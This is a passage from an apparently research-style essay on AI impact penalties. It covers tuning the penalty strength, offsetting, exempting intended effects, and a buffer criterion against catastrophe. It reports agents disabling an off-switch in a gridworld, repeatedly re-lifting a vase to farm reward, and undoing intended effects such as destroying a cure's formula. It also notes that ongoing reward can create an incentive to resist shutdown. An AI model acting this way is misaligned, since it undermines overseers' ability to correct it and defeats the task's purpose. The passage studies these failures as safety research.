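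The learning version failed in Correction because it compared each action with a single step of doing nothing. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent stays switched on. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.996, so each step counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although disabling the switch has raised the agent's attainable value by 250 compared with being shut down. The planning version followed the consequences for nine steps, so its penalty reflected the larger difference.

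The learning agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those values, it didn't go to the goal in Options or Damage either. So no value of λ produced the best outcome in all five environments, even though every task gave the same reward.

Turner and colleagues also varied λ for the learning agent. In the Options environment, the agent began to cause the side effect when λ was low. When λ was above 1, it no longer completed the task in any of the goal-square environments. They concluded that a designer can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. When the discount factor was low, the agent's attainable values depended heavily on its immediate surroundings, so even ordinary movement carried a substantial penalty.

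In a later experiment, from *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the episode continued for 20 steps even after the agent reached the goal, so the agent could collect reward repeatedly for the same penalty. To compensate, the experimenters multiplied the task reward by 0.004 and set λ to 0.01. The penalty formula had also changed to an average over the auxiliary goals, without the division by total ability, so 0.01 and 0.67 are not comparable. Keeping λ fixed while the reward available for a given impact increased would have partly tested the problem in the previous section, but the experimenters adjusted for the increase.

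### A separate search in each environment

In their relative reachability experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each penalty in each environment. They tried eight strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes. They measured performance with a function that reflected the designer's real preferences and that the agent couldn't see.

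The three main environments all gave 50 points for completing the task. In Sushi, the agent should leave a customer's dish on the conveyor belt. In Vase, it should take a vase off a belt and not put it back. In Box, it should take a slightly longer route instead of pushing a box into a corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three with the stepwise inaction baseline.

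Each environment had at least one suitable strength among the eight, but these results don't show that any single strength would have worked in all three. The search also relied on the score, which a real designer doesn't have. Only Box really needed a penalty. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, but 0 in Box.

In Box, no choice of λ could fix the simpler measure that Krakovna and colleagues also tested, which relative reachability was meant to improve on. The simpler measure gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible in this environment, so the safe and unsafe routes carried equal penalties. The unsafe route was slightly faster, so no λ could make it score worse than the safe one, and the simpler measure scored 0 with every baseline.

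### One schedule for four SafeLife tasks

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves around the grid and earns points by creating cells in marked places or removing unwanted red ones. Green patterns unrelated to the task are often nearby, and many are fragile. The side-effect score compares the final positions of the green cells with the positions they would have had if the agent had done nothing.

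Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran the main test of AUP in this game, reported in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used a single auxiliary reward function. To create it, they let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, which became the reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to pursue that reward, and the final 3.9 million steps training on the task with the penalty.

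During the final stage, λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. Starting low gave the agent time to learn the task before the penalty had much effect. The setting that transferred between tasks was therefore this schedule rather than a single value of λ.

The experimenters tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, then used them on the other three tasks. They did change the training for two of these, giving every agent an extra million steps on append-still and some practice on append-still-easy before append-spawn. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

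| Task | What the agent does | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | creates cells | higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| prune-still-easy | removes red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| append-still | creates cells among more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| append-spawn | creates cells near random sources of new ones | 111% | 39% |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks without a new search for λ, which is the best evidence so far that a setting can be reused. It worked less well on append-still and prune-still-easy. On append-still, the agent earned less reward and still caused nearly two-thirds of the side effects. Changing λ would probably not have fixed both problems, because raising it would tend to reduce the reward further and lowering it to allow more side effects.

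The differences between tasks may also be partly chance. In a second set of runs on append-still-easy with the default settings, AUP's side effects were just over half of the unpenalised agent's, compared with 28% in the first set. That difference is about two-thirds as large as the one between the 28% and the 63% on append-still. Turner and colleagues note that the results seemed sensitive to which levels the computer generated for training.

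The second set of runs also included final values of λ above the default of 0.1. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. Since 0.1 was the lowest final value tested, the runs show roughly where the setting becomes too strict, but not where it becomes too lenient.

A cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the starting state, transferred less well. The experimenters used the same strength on every task. On the three tasks without random sources of cells, the penalty kept side effects low but reduced reward somewhat. On append-spawn, the task was still to create cells, but cells also kept appearing whatever the agent did. There the agent moved erratically and usually earned no reward.

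Wainwright and Eckersley had already tested a very simple impact penalty, which produced safe behaviour only in limited scenarios. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) found that its SafeLife results depended strongly on the penalty setting. Agents that performed well often had large side effects, and some agents with few side effects barely did anything.

### The missing test of ambition

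These experiments test whether a setting transfers between environments, not between tasks of different ambition. In four of the five AUP gridworlds, the agent had to reach a goal square. The hazards and layouts changed, but the reward was always 1. In Krakovna and colleagues' three main environments, the reward was always 50, and the tasks were again small, such as moving a vase or crossing a room.

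SafeLife tasks involve more change, but Wainwright and Eckersley's scoring rules award points for each part of it separately. The agent earns three points for a new cell on a goal and one for removing a red cell, so it can earn twice as much for creating cells in a level that has twice as many to create. The value per unit of intended effect stays roughly constant as the task grows, much as it did when the designer scored the book and the disease on a common scale. Larger levels alone would therefore not show what happens when a more ambitious task offers no more points than a modest one.

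In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which includes both sets of AUP experiments, Turner (2022) suggests a step towards larger tasks. An agent would first learn to handle vases, clean and make widgets. The designer would then give it "a more ambitious primary objective" and use those earlier skills as its auxiliary goals, so that the penalty would discourage it from breaking vases or making a mess. Turner offers this as a speculative example and does not test it or give a value for λ.

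No published experiment from 2021 to 2026 appears to vary the size of the intended effect while keeping λ fixed. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues listed choosing the penalty's strength among the practical difficulties of impact penalties. Research on side effects in agents built on language models has mostly been about evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). In one such evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models attempted 201 office tasks and made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. Benchmarks like this measure side effects but don't vary the strength of a penalty against them.

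The missing test could be quite small. Imagine a kitchen gridworld in which the agent earns 1 point for an omelette, however many eggs the recipe needs. A shortcut gains an extra 0.05 but breaks a vase. Suppose the measure is relative reachability without discounting, nobody can mend anything, and a state is simply a list of which objects are intact. Each break then makes half of the remaining states unreachable. The first break has an impact of 1/2, the second adds 1/4, the third adds 1/8, and so on. The working range can be calculated for each recipe:

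| Eggs needed | Impact of the omelette | Extra impact of the vase | Working range for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 to 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.4 to 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.0625 | 0.8 to 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | none |

At λ = 1, the agent can be expected to protect the vase while making omelettes of up to three eggs, and to break it on the way to making larger ones. The total impact can never exceed 1, so a larger recipe doesn't stop the agent from acting, but the broken eggs account for so much of that maximum that breaking the vase adds little. If the measure simply added up the broken objects, an agent with a fixed λ would protect the vase until the recipe became too large, and then refuse to cook.

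## Can the intended effects be removed before the penalty is scaled?

The upper limit on λ exists only because the penalty covers the intended effect as well as the side effects. A designer could instead remove the intended effect from the measurement first and multiply only the remainder by λ. The agent would then receive no penalty for ending a disease, however many lives that changed, and would lose reward only for damage that wasn't necessary for the task. Armstrong and Levinstein give a reason to think this could work. Designers can't list in advance all the harms an AI might do, but they often have a much clearer idea of the good they want from it.

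In the three-plan example, the careful plan now scores $u$ and the careless plan scores $u + g - \lambda S$. The careful plan beats doing nothing at any λ, and it beats the careless plan whenever λ is above $g/S$. That limit is 0.025 for the errand and 0.00025 for the large task, so every λ above 0.025 suits both. At λ = 0.1, the scores are:

| Plan | Errand | Large task |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
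| Careful | 1 | 1 |
| Careless | 0.85 | −18.95 |

Removing the intended effect also helps in the version of the large task that had no working range, where skipping the checks added a side effect of only 20. The careless plan then scores 1.05 − 2 = −0.95, so the agent does the checks.

### How accurate the separation has to be

Suppose the designer makes a mistake, and a share ε of the intended effect stays in the measurement. The careful plan then scores $u - \lambda\varepsilon N$, so the agent does the task only if λ is below $u/(\varepsilon N)$. The large task has a value of 1 and an intended effect of 1,000, and protecting the vase on the errand still takes a λ above 0.025. One setting can serve both tasks only if

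$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{0.025 \times 1{,}000} = 0.04$$

The designer therefore has to recognise more than 96% of the cure's measured impact as intended. Even that leaves almost no room for choosing λ, because the share that can go unrecognised, ε, shrinks as λ rises. The limit is 1% at λ = 0.1 and 0.4% at λ = 0.25, the value needed to stop the robot scratching the table. The agent may also cure only the worst-affected region, since curing the rest adds just 0.4 in value for another 700 units of impact. Getting the full cure at a λ just above 0.025 requires an ε below about 2.3%.

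The tolerable ε shrinks as the intended effect grows. At λ = 0.025, a task worth 1 with an intended effect of a million would need an ε below 0.004%. An imperfect separation raises the limit on ambition but does not remove it. For a task worth 1, removing 99% of the intended effect from the penalty raises the largest intended effect the agent will accept from 40 to 4,000.

The opposite mistake is to remove part of a side effect. At λ = 0.1, the agent gives up a shortcut that gains it 0.05 only if the shortcut adds more than 0.5 units of penalised impact. Breaking the vase counts as 2 units, so the robot would still go round it if the designer wrongly removed almost three-quarters of that impact. Skipping the checks adds 200 units, so the designer could wrongly remove almost 99.75% of that and the agent would still do the checks. But if a side effect is removed completely, no value of λ will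 deter the agent from causing it.

If the penalty covers too much of the intended effect, the agent does nothing, as it does when λ is too high. The designer will therefore notice this mistake sooner than exempting too much.

### What counts as a side effect

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, treats only unnecessary effects as side effects, so breaking a vase counts but breaking eggs for an omelette does not.

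Whether an effect is necessary depends on the alternatives. If the robot is too wide for the gap beside the vase and has no other way round, breaking the vase is necessary. The designer also has to decide how much worse an alternative can be before the effect counts as necessary anyway. Most people would accept a two-second detour to save a vase, but perhaps not a ten-hour one. In their work on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues used the penalty strength to set this limit. A designer who removes the intended effects before scaling the penalty has to set it some other way.

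Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, count undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a side effect is any change the system makes that the objective didn't specify. The definitions give different answers for quite ordinary cases:

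| Effect | Unnecessary? | Undesired? | Unspecified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs broken for an omelette | no | no | yes, unless the designer listed the eggs |
| Pedestrians splashed by a self-driving car when every route has puddles | no | yes | yes |
| Cured patients living longer and voting | unclear | no | yes, unless the designer listed it |

The puddle example comes from Saisubramanian and colleagues, who treat the splashing as an unavoidable side effect. If the designer removes everything unavoidable from the penalty, the agent has no reason to hold back when a task can't be done without serious harm. The old upper limit on λ gave it a reason, because it made the agent refuse tasks whose unavoidable impact was large relative to their value. Without that limit, an agent would flood a valley to reach a goal worth 0.01 points if it couldn't reach the goal without flooding.

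What the cured patients later do, such as voting, is harder to classify. A cure doesn't strictly require their votes, since an agent could end the disease and then keep every former patient away from the polls, but nobody who asked for a cure would want that. On AXRP, Filan raised the same difficulty with an AI that invents something like the internet, where most of the benefit comes from what people later do with it. An agent might produce an invention that technically met the request but that nobody could use. Krakovna thought that distinguishing such benefits from side effects might require information about human preferences.

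### Offsetting

An agent may undo its own effects to lower the measured impact, which is called offsetting. This is harmful if it undoes the intended effects of the task, but it is what the designer wants if it undoes side effects.

The harmful kind appears in the conveyor-belt environment, where the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline, the rescued vase counts as impact as long as it stays intact, so the agent's best plan is to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

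The stepwise inaction baseline fixes this, because doing nothing leaves the rescued vase safe and putting it back would be a fresh impact. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the agent should offset. The agent has to go to the shops, so it opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the future breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The ordinary inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house whose door never opened, so closing the door reduces the penalty.

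According to Krakovna and colleagues, whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent should not undo the rescue of the vase in the conveyor-belt task, because saving the vase is the objective, but it should close the door it opened only to get to the shops.

The example of a cure shows how much this matters for a shared λ. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for producing a working cure, and that developing it counts as 3 units of impact. People using the cure adds another 997 units. With the full penalty, the inaction baseline and λ = 0.1, letting people have the cure scores 1 − 100 = −99, while developing it and then destroying the formula scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. In the three-plan example, an agent with this setting left the disease alone. If destroying the formula is added as a fourth plan, the agent chooses that instead, and still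 nobody is cured.

### Rewarding every state in which the task is complete

Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary inaction baseline, which allows offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the effects that matter. The designer gives the agent 1 point for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for lifting it off the belt, so breaking the vase later loses future reward. Krakovna said on AXRP that the reward function covers what the agent should do and the impact measure covers what it shouldn't. In an early version of the conveyor-belt environment, which rewarded the act of lifting, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off again, until Krakovna changed the environment so that the agent couldn't catch the vase a second time.

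This method can stop harmful offsetting, but it leaves the intended effect in the penalty. Suppose that in every period after the disease ends, the agent earns $u$ and loses $\lambda N$. It leaves the cure in place only if $u$ is greater than $\lambda N$, so λ has the same upper limit as before. At λ = 0.1, the designer would have to set $u$ above 100 points per period to stop the agent from undoing the cure.

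The first of three objections from Lindner and colleagues is that states in which the task is complete can still contain side effects, and a reward big enough to prevent offsetting may also be big enough to make the agent ignore them. If the reward is 100 points, a shortcut that improves the result by 5% is worth 5 points. At λ = 0.1, the agent would accept up to 50 units of damage for it, equivalent to twenty-five broken vases.

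Their second objection is that many tasks have no clear point of completion. A system that runs a power grid or teaches a class, for example, receives its reward gradually as it works. The third is that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has an incentive to stop anyone from switching it off, and that incentive grows as the designer increases the reward.

The gridworld experiments in the 2020 paper included tasks with irreversible intended effects, though not the conveyor belt with the vase. The agent had to collect two or three coins, which vanished when collected, and boxes were in the way. An agent with a bonus for being able to return to the starting state lost that bonus when it collected the first coin. It then pushed boxes against walls as freely as an agent with no bonus, causing an average of two side effects in the two-coin task and three in the three-coin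 task.

Krakovna and colleagues' own method rewards the agent for staying able to do many possible future tasks, and in predictable environments it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. An exact version caused no side effects with two coins. An approximation that takes less computation caused an average of 0.53 side effects with two coins and 1.04 with three. So a measure that keeps counting effects after the first irreversible change can preserve some caution without separating out the intended effects, at least when the intended effect is a few coins. The experimenters searched for a suitable scale in each environment, so the results don't show that one setting would have worked in both.

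On AXRP, Krakovna mentioned that the baseline could also be reset when the agent completes the task. The new baseline would include the cure, so the agent would gain nothing by destroying it. Krakovna called this "a bit hacky". It also resets too much. Suppose the task is to build a nuclear power plant that will pollute its surroundings unless the agent cleans up. If the reset happens when the plant is finished, the coming pollution becomes part of the baseline, and the agent has no reason to prevent it.

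### Exempting whatever the goal causes

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The designer finds the goal state on the graph and follows the arrows out of it. The agent must not interfere with the states they lead to, but it may offset anything else. On the shopping trip, the broken vase follows from the open door, not from having the groceries, so the agent may prevent it. With the cure, longer lives, extra votes and closed hospital wards all follow from the end of the disease, so the agent must leave them alone.

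Lindner and colleagues offer this as a way to sort good offsetting from bad. A designer could also use it for the separation proposal by removing everything downstream of the goal from the penalty. Ending the disease would then carry almost no penalty, because most of its 1,000 units are downstream of the goal.

The method needs a causal graph of the agent's environment, which exists for a gridworld but not for a society. It also needs a distinct goal state, and Lindner and colleagues leave extending the method to tasks without one as an open problem.

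Even with a perfect graph, the result depends on which state the designer labels as the goal, and two goals that sound almost the same can give different results. Suppose the unchecked drug damages some patients' livers. If the goal is "the disease has ended", the liver damage is not downstream of it, because the drug causes the two separately. The damage stays in the penalty, so the agent does the checks. If the goal is "everyone has received the drug", the damage is downstream of the goal, and the agent can ignore it at any λ.

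A state can also have several causes. Hospitals may close because nobody has the disease any more, or because the agent bought them for their equipment. Exempting the number of open hospitals from the penalty would excuse both. The designer would have to exempt only the route by which the cure closes hospitals, which requires a graph far more detailed than a list of things the cure affects.

### Asking a person what may change

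A designer who can't work out the intended effects in advance could have the agent ask the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building with boxes, doors and a carpet. Some routes to the switch involve moving a box or dirtying the carpet, and the robot doesn't know which of these changes its user would mind.

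Zhang and colleagues start from the rule that a safe agent changes only the features its user has explicitly permitted it to change. The agent first plans within those permissions, then selects questions about other features by minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst-case shortfall is smallest. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same three researchers aim to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

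Their agents obey permissions instead of weighing a penalty, but a designer could also use the answers to decide what to leave out of a penalty. That would work well for the switch. For the disease, if the cure's impact were spread evenly over 10,000 features of society, such as the number of pensioners and the price of hospital beds, the user would have to approve more than 9,600 of them to stay within the 4% tolerance. Good questions help less when the purpose of the task is to change thousands of things than when the agent needs to change only a few features to reach its goal.

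Saisubramanian and colleagues list further problems with relying on feedback. It is expensive to collect, it can be biased or late, and the agent may not represent the world in terms its user understands. In their survey of methods, they classify the 2018 approach as suited to side effects that are avoidable, observable and certain to follow from an action. The effects of a new drug often have none of these properties. Permission can also be too broad. A user who agrees that the number of pensioners may change is thinking of people who survive the disease, but the permission would also cover a plan that reduced the number.

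### Comparing only the plans that finish the task

The intended effect causes trouble only when the agent compares a plan with doing nothing, so a designer could leave that effect in the measurement and rule out doing nothing.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method built this way. The agent first works out how much task reward it could earn. The designer sets a slack, which is the most reward the agent may give up, and the agent picks the least harmful plan within that slack. With a slack of 0.06, both the careful plan (worth 1) and the careless plan (worth 1.05) are allowed on either task. Doing nothing and curing only one region both fall too far below the best plan to be allowed. The agent therefore chooses the careful plan for both the errand and the disease, without λ or a list of intended effects.

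The method from Saisubramanian and colleagues, however, uses a harm penalty learned from feedback about bad outcomes. Replacing that penalty with a general impact measure would bring offsetting back, because the agent could collect the reward and then destroy the formula. That plan also earns the full point, so it falls within the slack, and it has by far the least impact. The intended effect cancels out only if every allowed plan produces it. The method also commits the agent to doing the task however much harm the best plan involves, so Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it unsuitable when side effects could be safety-critical.

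### Leaving the task's reward out of AUP

A later version of AUP replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. The reasoning is that an agent seeks power to do better at its task, so a designer can limit power-seeking by penalising growth in the agent's ability to do that task.

Simply substituting the task into the old formula would penalise the agent for every point it earned, because the value $Q(s,a)$ includes the reward for the current step. The later version leaves this immediate reward out and compares only what the agent could earn afterwards. It ignores decreases, and it divides any increase by the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step:

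$$\lambda \cdot \frac{\max\big(V_{\text{after acting}} - V_{\text{after doing nothing}},\ 0\big)}{V_{\text{now}} - Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

Each $V$ is the most task reward the agent could expect to collect from that point on. In the gridworlds where reaching the goal ended the episode, the original AUP agent received a penalty of λ for finishing. The agent here receives no such penalty, because finishing reduces the task reward it can still earn. By the same reasoning, the final step of ending a disease would carry no penalty, however many people it saved.

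The penalty falls on the preparation instead. When a step earns nothing yet but is the best available move towards the goal, the increase in the numerator is almost equal to the loss in the denominator, so the penalty is about λ, whatever the task. A plan with a thousand such steps would have a total penalty of about 1,000λ. The penalty is now closer to a limit on difficulty than on ambition, since a long project with a tiny result, such as making the two identical strawberries, is penalized more than a quick one that changes the world.

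This has some safety benefits. In the Correction gridworld, the learning agent with the original penalty disabled its off-switch at any λ up to 1. With the later version, it did so only up to 0.125. But the later version no longer protects the vase. Breaking the vase doesn't make the robot any better at fetching books, except by saving a little time, and the penalty on the quicker route is the same whether or not a vase is in the way. So with this version, no single λ works for both tasks in the running example, because none gives the robot a reason to avoid the vase. This version also doesn't penalise reward that the agent collects immediately, which is safe only if collecting it is harmless.

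### Comparing worlds with the same message

Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the agent's output. They imagine an AI in a sealed box that affects the world by sending a message, $O$. Their ordinary penalty compares the world in which the AI is switched on, $X$, with the world in which it is not, $\neg X$. They modify it so that both worlds contain the same message:

$$\text{Penalty} = \max_w \big|\,P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)\,\big|$$

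$V_w$ describes the world $w$ using the many coarse variables that measure impact. The second probability makes sense only if the message is possible without the AI, so a back-up system sends a random message when the AI is off.

Suppose the AI's message names a compound that cures the disease. The penalty compares this world with one in which the back-up system happened to name the same compound. People read the message, make the drug and end the disease in both worlds, so none of this counts as impact. If the AI also copied itself onto other computers, that would happen in only one of the worlds, so the penalty would count it. This method almost completely removes the intended effect from the penalty, without requiring a list of what a cure would change.

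The method's weakness is that it also exempts everything else in the message. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the method blocks other routes of influence and confines the risk to the output, which can still be very dangerous. If the compound damages people's livers, it does so in both worlds, so the harm from skipping the checks has a measured impact of zero and no value of λ can deter it. The method is also of little use for the household robot, which works by moving around, because exempting its movements would also exempt breaking the vase.

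The second version exempts only the success of the AI's message, whereas the first exempted the message itself. Suppose the AI gives stock-market advice, and the owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold a year later. The penalty then compares worlds with and without the AI in which the owners make this announcement. This exempts getting rich but still penalizes unusual ways of getting rich, because the AI's world has to resemble one in which the owners got a random tip and were lucky.

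In the disease example, this version would handle the skipped checks better. The designers would announce success once the disease was gone. If cures found without an AI rarely damage the liver, a cure that does would make the AI's world stand out and raise the penalty. The designers wouldn't have to list a cure's effects or say which ones are good.

However, success must have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having the AI choose one of a thousand stocks, so that a random choice would be right one time in a thousand. Choosing the right compound from a thousand candidates would be similar and could end a disease, so the method allows some very ambitious tasks. It doesn't suit a cure that no person or random process would plausibly have found, because the comparison world is then so strange that resembling it is no assurance of safety.

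The announcement must also not be one of the AI's goals. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that telling the AI to bring about the announcement would be very dangerous, because the announcement is only loosely connected to what the designers want. An AI with that goal might find it easier to deceive or coerce the people making the announcement.

### How much the designer has to know about human values

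Impact penalties were attractive partly because the designer wouldn't have to tell the agent what people value. Separating intended effects from side effects seems to bring that requirement back, since somebody has to know that longer lives are an intended effect of a cure and liver damage is not. Krakovna doubts that an impact measure can be useful without such information. On AXRP, Krakovna was unsure whether adding it would be easier than teaching an agent human values in general, but thought a separate term for low impact might make the reward function easier for people to interpret.

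Defining side effects as the effects a task doesn't need makes identifying them a question of fact rather than of value, but the definition also covers some good effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work. The task doesn't require this, so a penalty on unnecessary effects would discourage it. Exempting the carbon capture means judging that it is good, and a designer who could make that judgement reliably for every effect would hardly need an impact penalty.

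The objection is weaker for small tasks. To exempt the errand's intended effect, the designer only needs to know that the book is supposed to move. Recognising what a task is for also takes less knowledge than ranking every possible state of the world, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein expected the good effects to be easier to define than the harms. But curing a disease affects most of a society, and the designer has to identify nearly all of the change correctly. More ambitious tasks therefore require more knowledge, and they were the reason for separating out the intended effects.

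Tuning is likely to lead designers to exempt too many effects, which is more dangerous than exempting too few. When an agent refuses to work on the disease, its designer can either lower λ or exempt more effects. Lowering λ visibly endangers the vase. Exempting more effects gets the agent working and leaves the vase as safe as before, so it will usually look like the better choice, even if the newly exempt effects include liver damage.

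Naiff and Goel consider even the definition of low impact unsettled, and they advise researchers to say openly when a solution depends on solving another part of the problem. Using a λ of 0.1 for both the errand and the disease depends on having a way to recognise 99% of a cure's consequences as intended without also excusing the harm from skipped checks.

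## Can the setting be chosen separately for each task?

A designer who can't list the intended consequences of a cure may still be able to estimate their total size, and that may be enough to choose λ separately for each task. In the running example, the robot fetches the book carefully with λ = 0.1 and the agent ends the disease carefully with λ = 0.0005, so a designer could switch between the two values.

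It is hard to find those values without already knowing what could go wrong. A task's working range runs from $g/S$ to $u/N$. The designer can estimate the upper limit because it depends only on the task's value and the size of its intended effect. The lower limit depends on the most tempting shortcut, and a designer who knew about the vase could have put it in the reward. In practice, then, the designer has to estimate the highest λ at which the agent will still do the task, set λ a little below that, and hope it is strict enough to prevent accidents nobody thought of.

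### Turner's buffer criterion

For catastrophes, a designer can sometimes do better than hope. The post in which TurnTrout proved the scaled domination criterion also gives a "buffer" criterion, which uses four estimates about a task whose utility runs from 0 to 1:

- $I_{\text{cat}}$, the least impact that any catastrophic plan could have
- $I_{\text{sat}}$, the greatest impact that a satisfactory plan would have
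- $u_{\text{top}}$, the utility of the best satisfactory plan
- $u_{\text{bottom}}$, the utility of the worst satisfactory plan

The criterion rests on two comparisons. A catastrophe scores at most $1 - \lambda I_{\text{cat}}$, because its utility can't exceed 1. Doing nothing scores at least 0, so the agent will never choose a catastrophe while λ is above $1/I_{\text{cat}}$. The best satisfactory plan scores at least $u_{\text{top}} - \lambda I_{\text{sat}}$, and an unsatisfactory plan scores less than $u_{\text{bottom}}$ even if it has no impact at all. The agent will therefore reject every unsatisfactory plan once λ is below $(u_{\text{top}} - u_{\text{bottom}})/I_{\text{sat}}$. A setting with both properties exists if

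$$\frac{1}{I_{\text{cat}}} < \lambda < \frac{u_{\text{top}} - u_{\text{bottom}}}{I_{\text{sat}}}$$

The designer doesn't have to know which plans are available or how badly the reward overrates a catastrophe. TurnTrout accepts that the estimates will be informal, but argues that they at least concern the right quantities, unlike a general feeling that the penalty is "probably severe enough".

The gap between the best and worst satisfactory plans matters because the agent might settle for less than the designer wants. In the earlier example, an agent with too high a λ cured one region and stopped. The criterion accounts for the worst case of this kind, in which a barely unsatisfactory plan has no impact.

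### The criterion applied to both tasks

Suppose satisfactory plans have utilities between 0.4 and 0.7, a spread of 0.3. Only plans that the reward overrates, which may include catastrophes, score higher. Suppose also that every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10,000. The post uses 1/λ, the amount of impact the agent will accept in return for one unit of utility.

| Intended effect of the task | Satisfactory once 1/λ is above | No catastrophe while 1/λ is below |
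|---|---|---|
| 1 (the errand) | 3.3 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 (the disease) | 3,333 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 16,667 | 10,000 |

Any value of 1/λ between 3,333 and 10,000 (λ between 0.0001 and 0.0003) gives satisfactory results and rules out catastrophe on both the errand and the disease. So one fixed setting can serve both tasks if the designer only cares about avoiding catastrophes.

A 1/λ of 5,000 won't protect the vase, because the agent will accept up to 250 units of damage for a gain of 0.05. That is small compared with a catastrophe, but it equals the damage from breaking 125 vases. The agent will also skip the checks on the new drug, because skipping them adds only 200 units. To get the checks done, the designer would have to keep 1/λ below 4,000.

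For the task with an intended effect of 5,000, no setting meets both conditions, so the designer loses the guarantee. With these numbers, the same is true of any task with an intended effect above 3,000. TurnTrout's refined criterion compares the catastrophe with a satisfactory plan instead of with doing nothing, but this only raises the limit to about 3,333 here.

A task can still have a safe setting without the guarantee, because the criterion is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the agent can do nothing, do the task for a utility of 0.7 and an impact of 5,000, or cause a catastrophe with a utility of 1 and an impact of 10,000. It does the task at any λ between 0.00006 and 0.00014. But if it also has a plan that falls just short of satisfactory and has almost no impact, it chooses that plan until λ is lowered close to 0.00006, almost exactly where the catastrophe becomes the best choice.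 A designer who hasn't seen the full list of plans can't tell which situation the agent is in.

Schimpf and Fluri, who reviewed three side-effect methods during an AI Safety Camp project, considered guarantees like this one very promising. They argue that a method has to work the first time an agent acts in the real world, and they found no comparable guarantees for relative reachability or for the method based on future tasks. But they add that an AUP agent has to learn its attainable values by exploring, so its measurements may be wrong at first. The criterion assumes that the agent measures impact correctly from the start.

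### Misjudging the size of a task

The criterion suggests a rule for choosing λ for each task. Somebody declares the size of the task, $D$, and the designer sets λ to $0.3/D$, the highest value at which the agent is sure to do a satisfactory job if the declaration is right. This is the same as measuring side effects as a fraction of the declared size. The table shows the results of different declarations for the two tasks. The careful plan is now worth 0.7, to fit the scale above, and the shortcuts still gain 0.05.

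| Declared size | λ | Errand (true size 1) | Disease (true size 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | careful | does nothing |
| 10 | 0.03 | careful | does nothing |
| 100 | 0.003 | breaks the vase | does nothing |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | breaks the vase | careful |
| 2,000 | 0.00015 | breaks the vase | skips the checks |
| 100,000 | 0.000003 | may choose a catastrophe | may choose a catastrophe |

With correct declarations, the agent does both tasks carefully, which no single λ could achieve when the two tasks had the same value. Somebody can overstate the errand twelvefold before the robot breaks the vase, but overstating the disease by slightly more than 20% makes the agent skip the checks. Understating the disease does harm only if the error is larger, since the agent still ends the disease carefully if the declared size is 430.

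As with λ, a declaration that is too cautious is easier to notice than one that is too permissive, so it makes sense to start low and raise it only if the agent refuses to work.

No declaration helps with a task that has no working range, such as the cure when skipping the checks adds only 20 units.

### Who declares the size?

The designer understands the units of the deviation measure and can make an estimate in advance. That is reasonable for a factory robot with a dozen jobs, but the designer of a general-purpose assistant doesn't know what people will ask it to do. Even so, the designer can set a minimum λ that no declaration can override. With the numbers above, a minimum slightly above 0.0001 rules out catastrophes on every task, though the agent may refuse some very large tasks.

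The user knows what the task is for but probably has no idea whether it counts as 10 units of impact or 10,000. A user whose agent won't act can get it working by declaring a bigger task, and may see no harm in doing so. Other people may be harmed, as when somebody in a hurry skips the checks on a drug.

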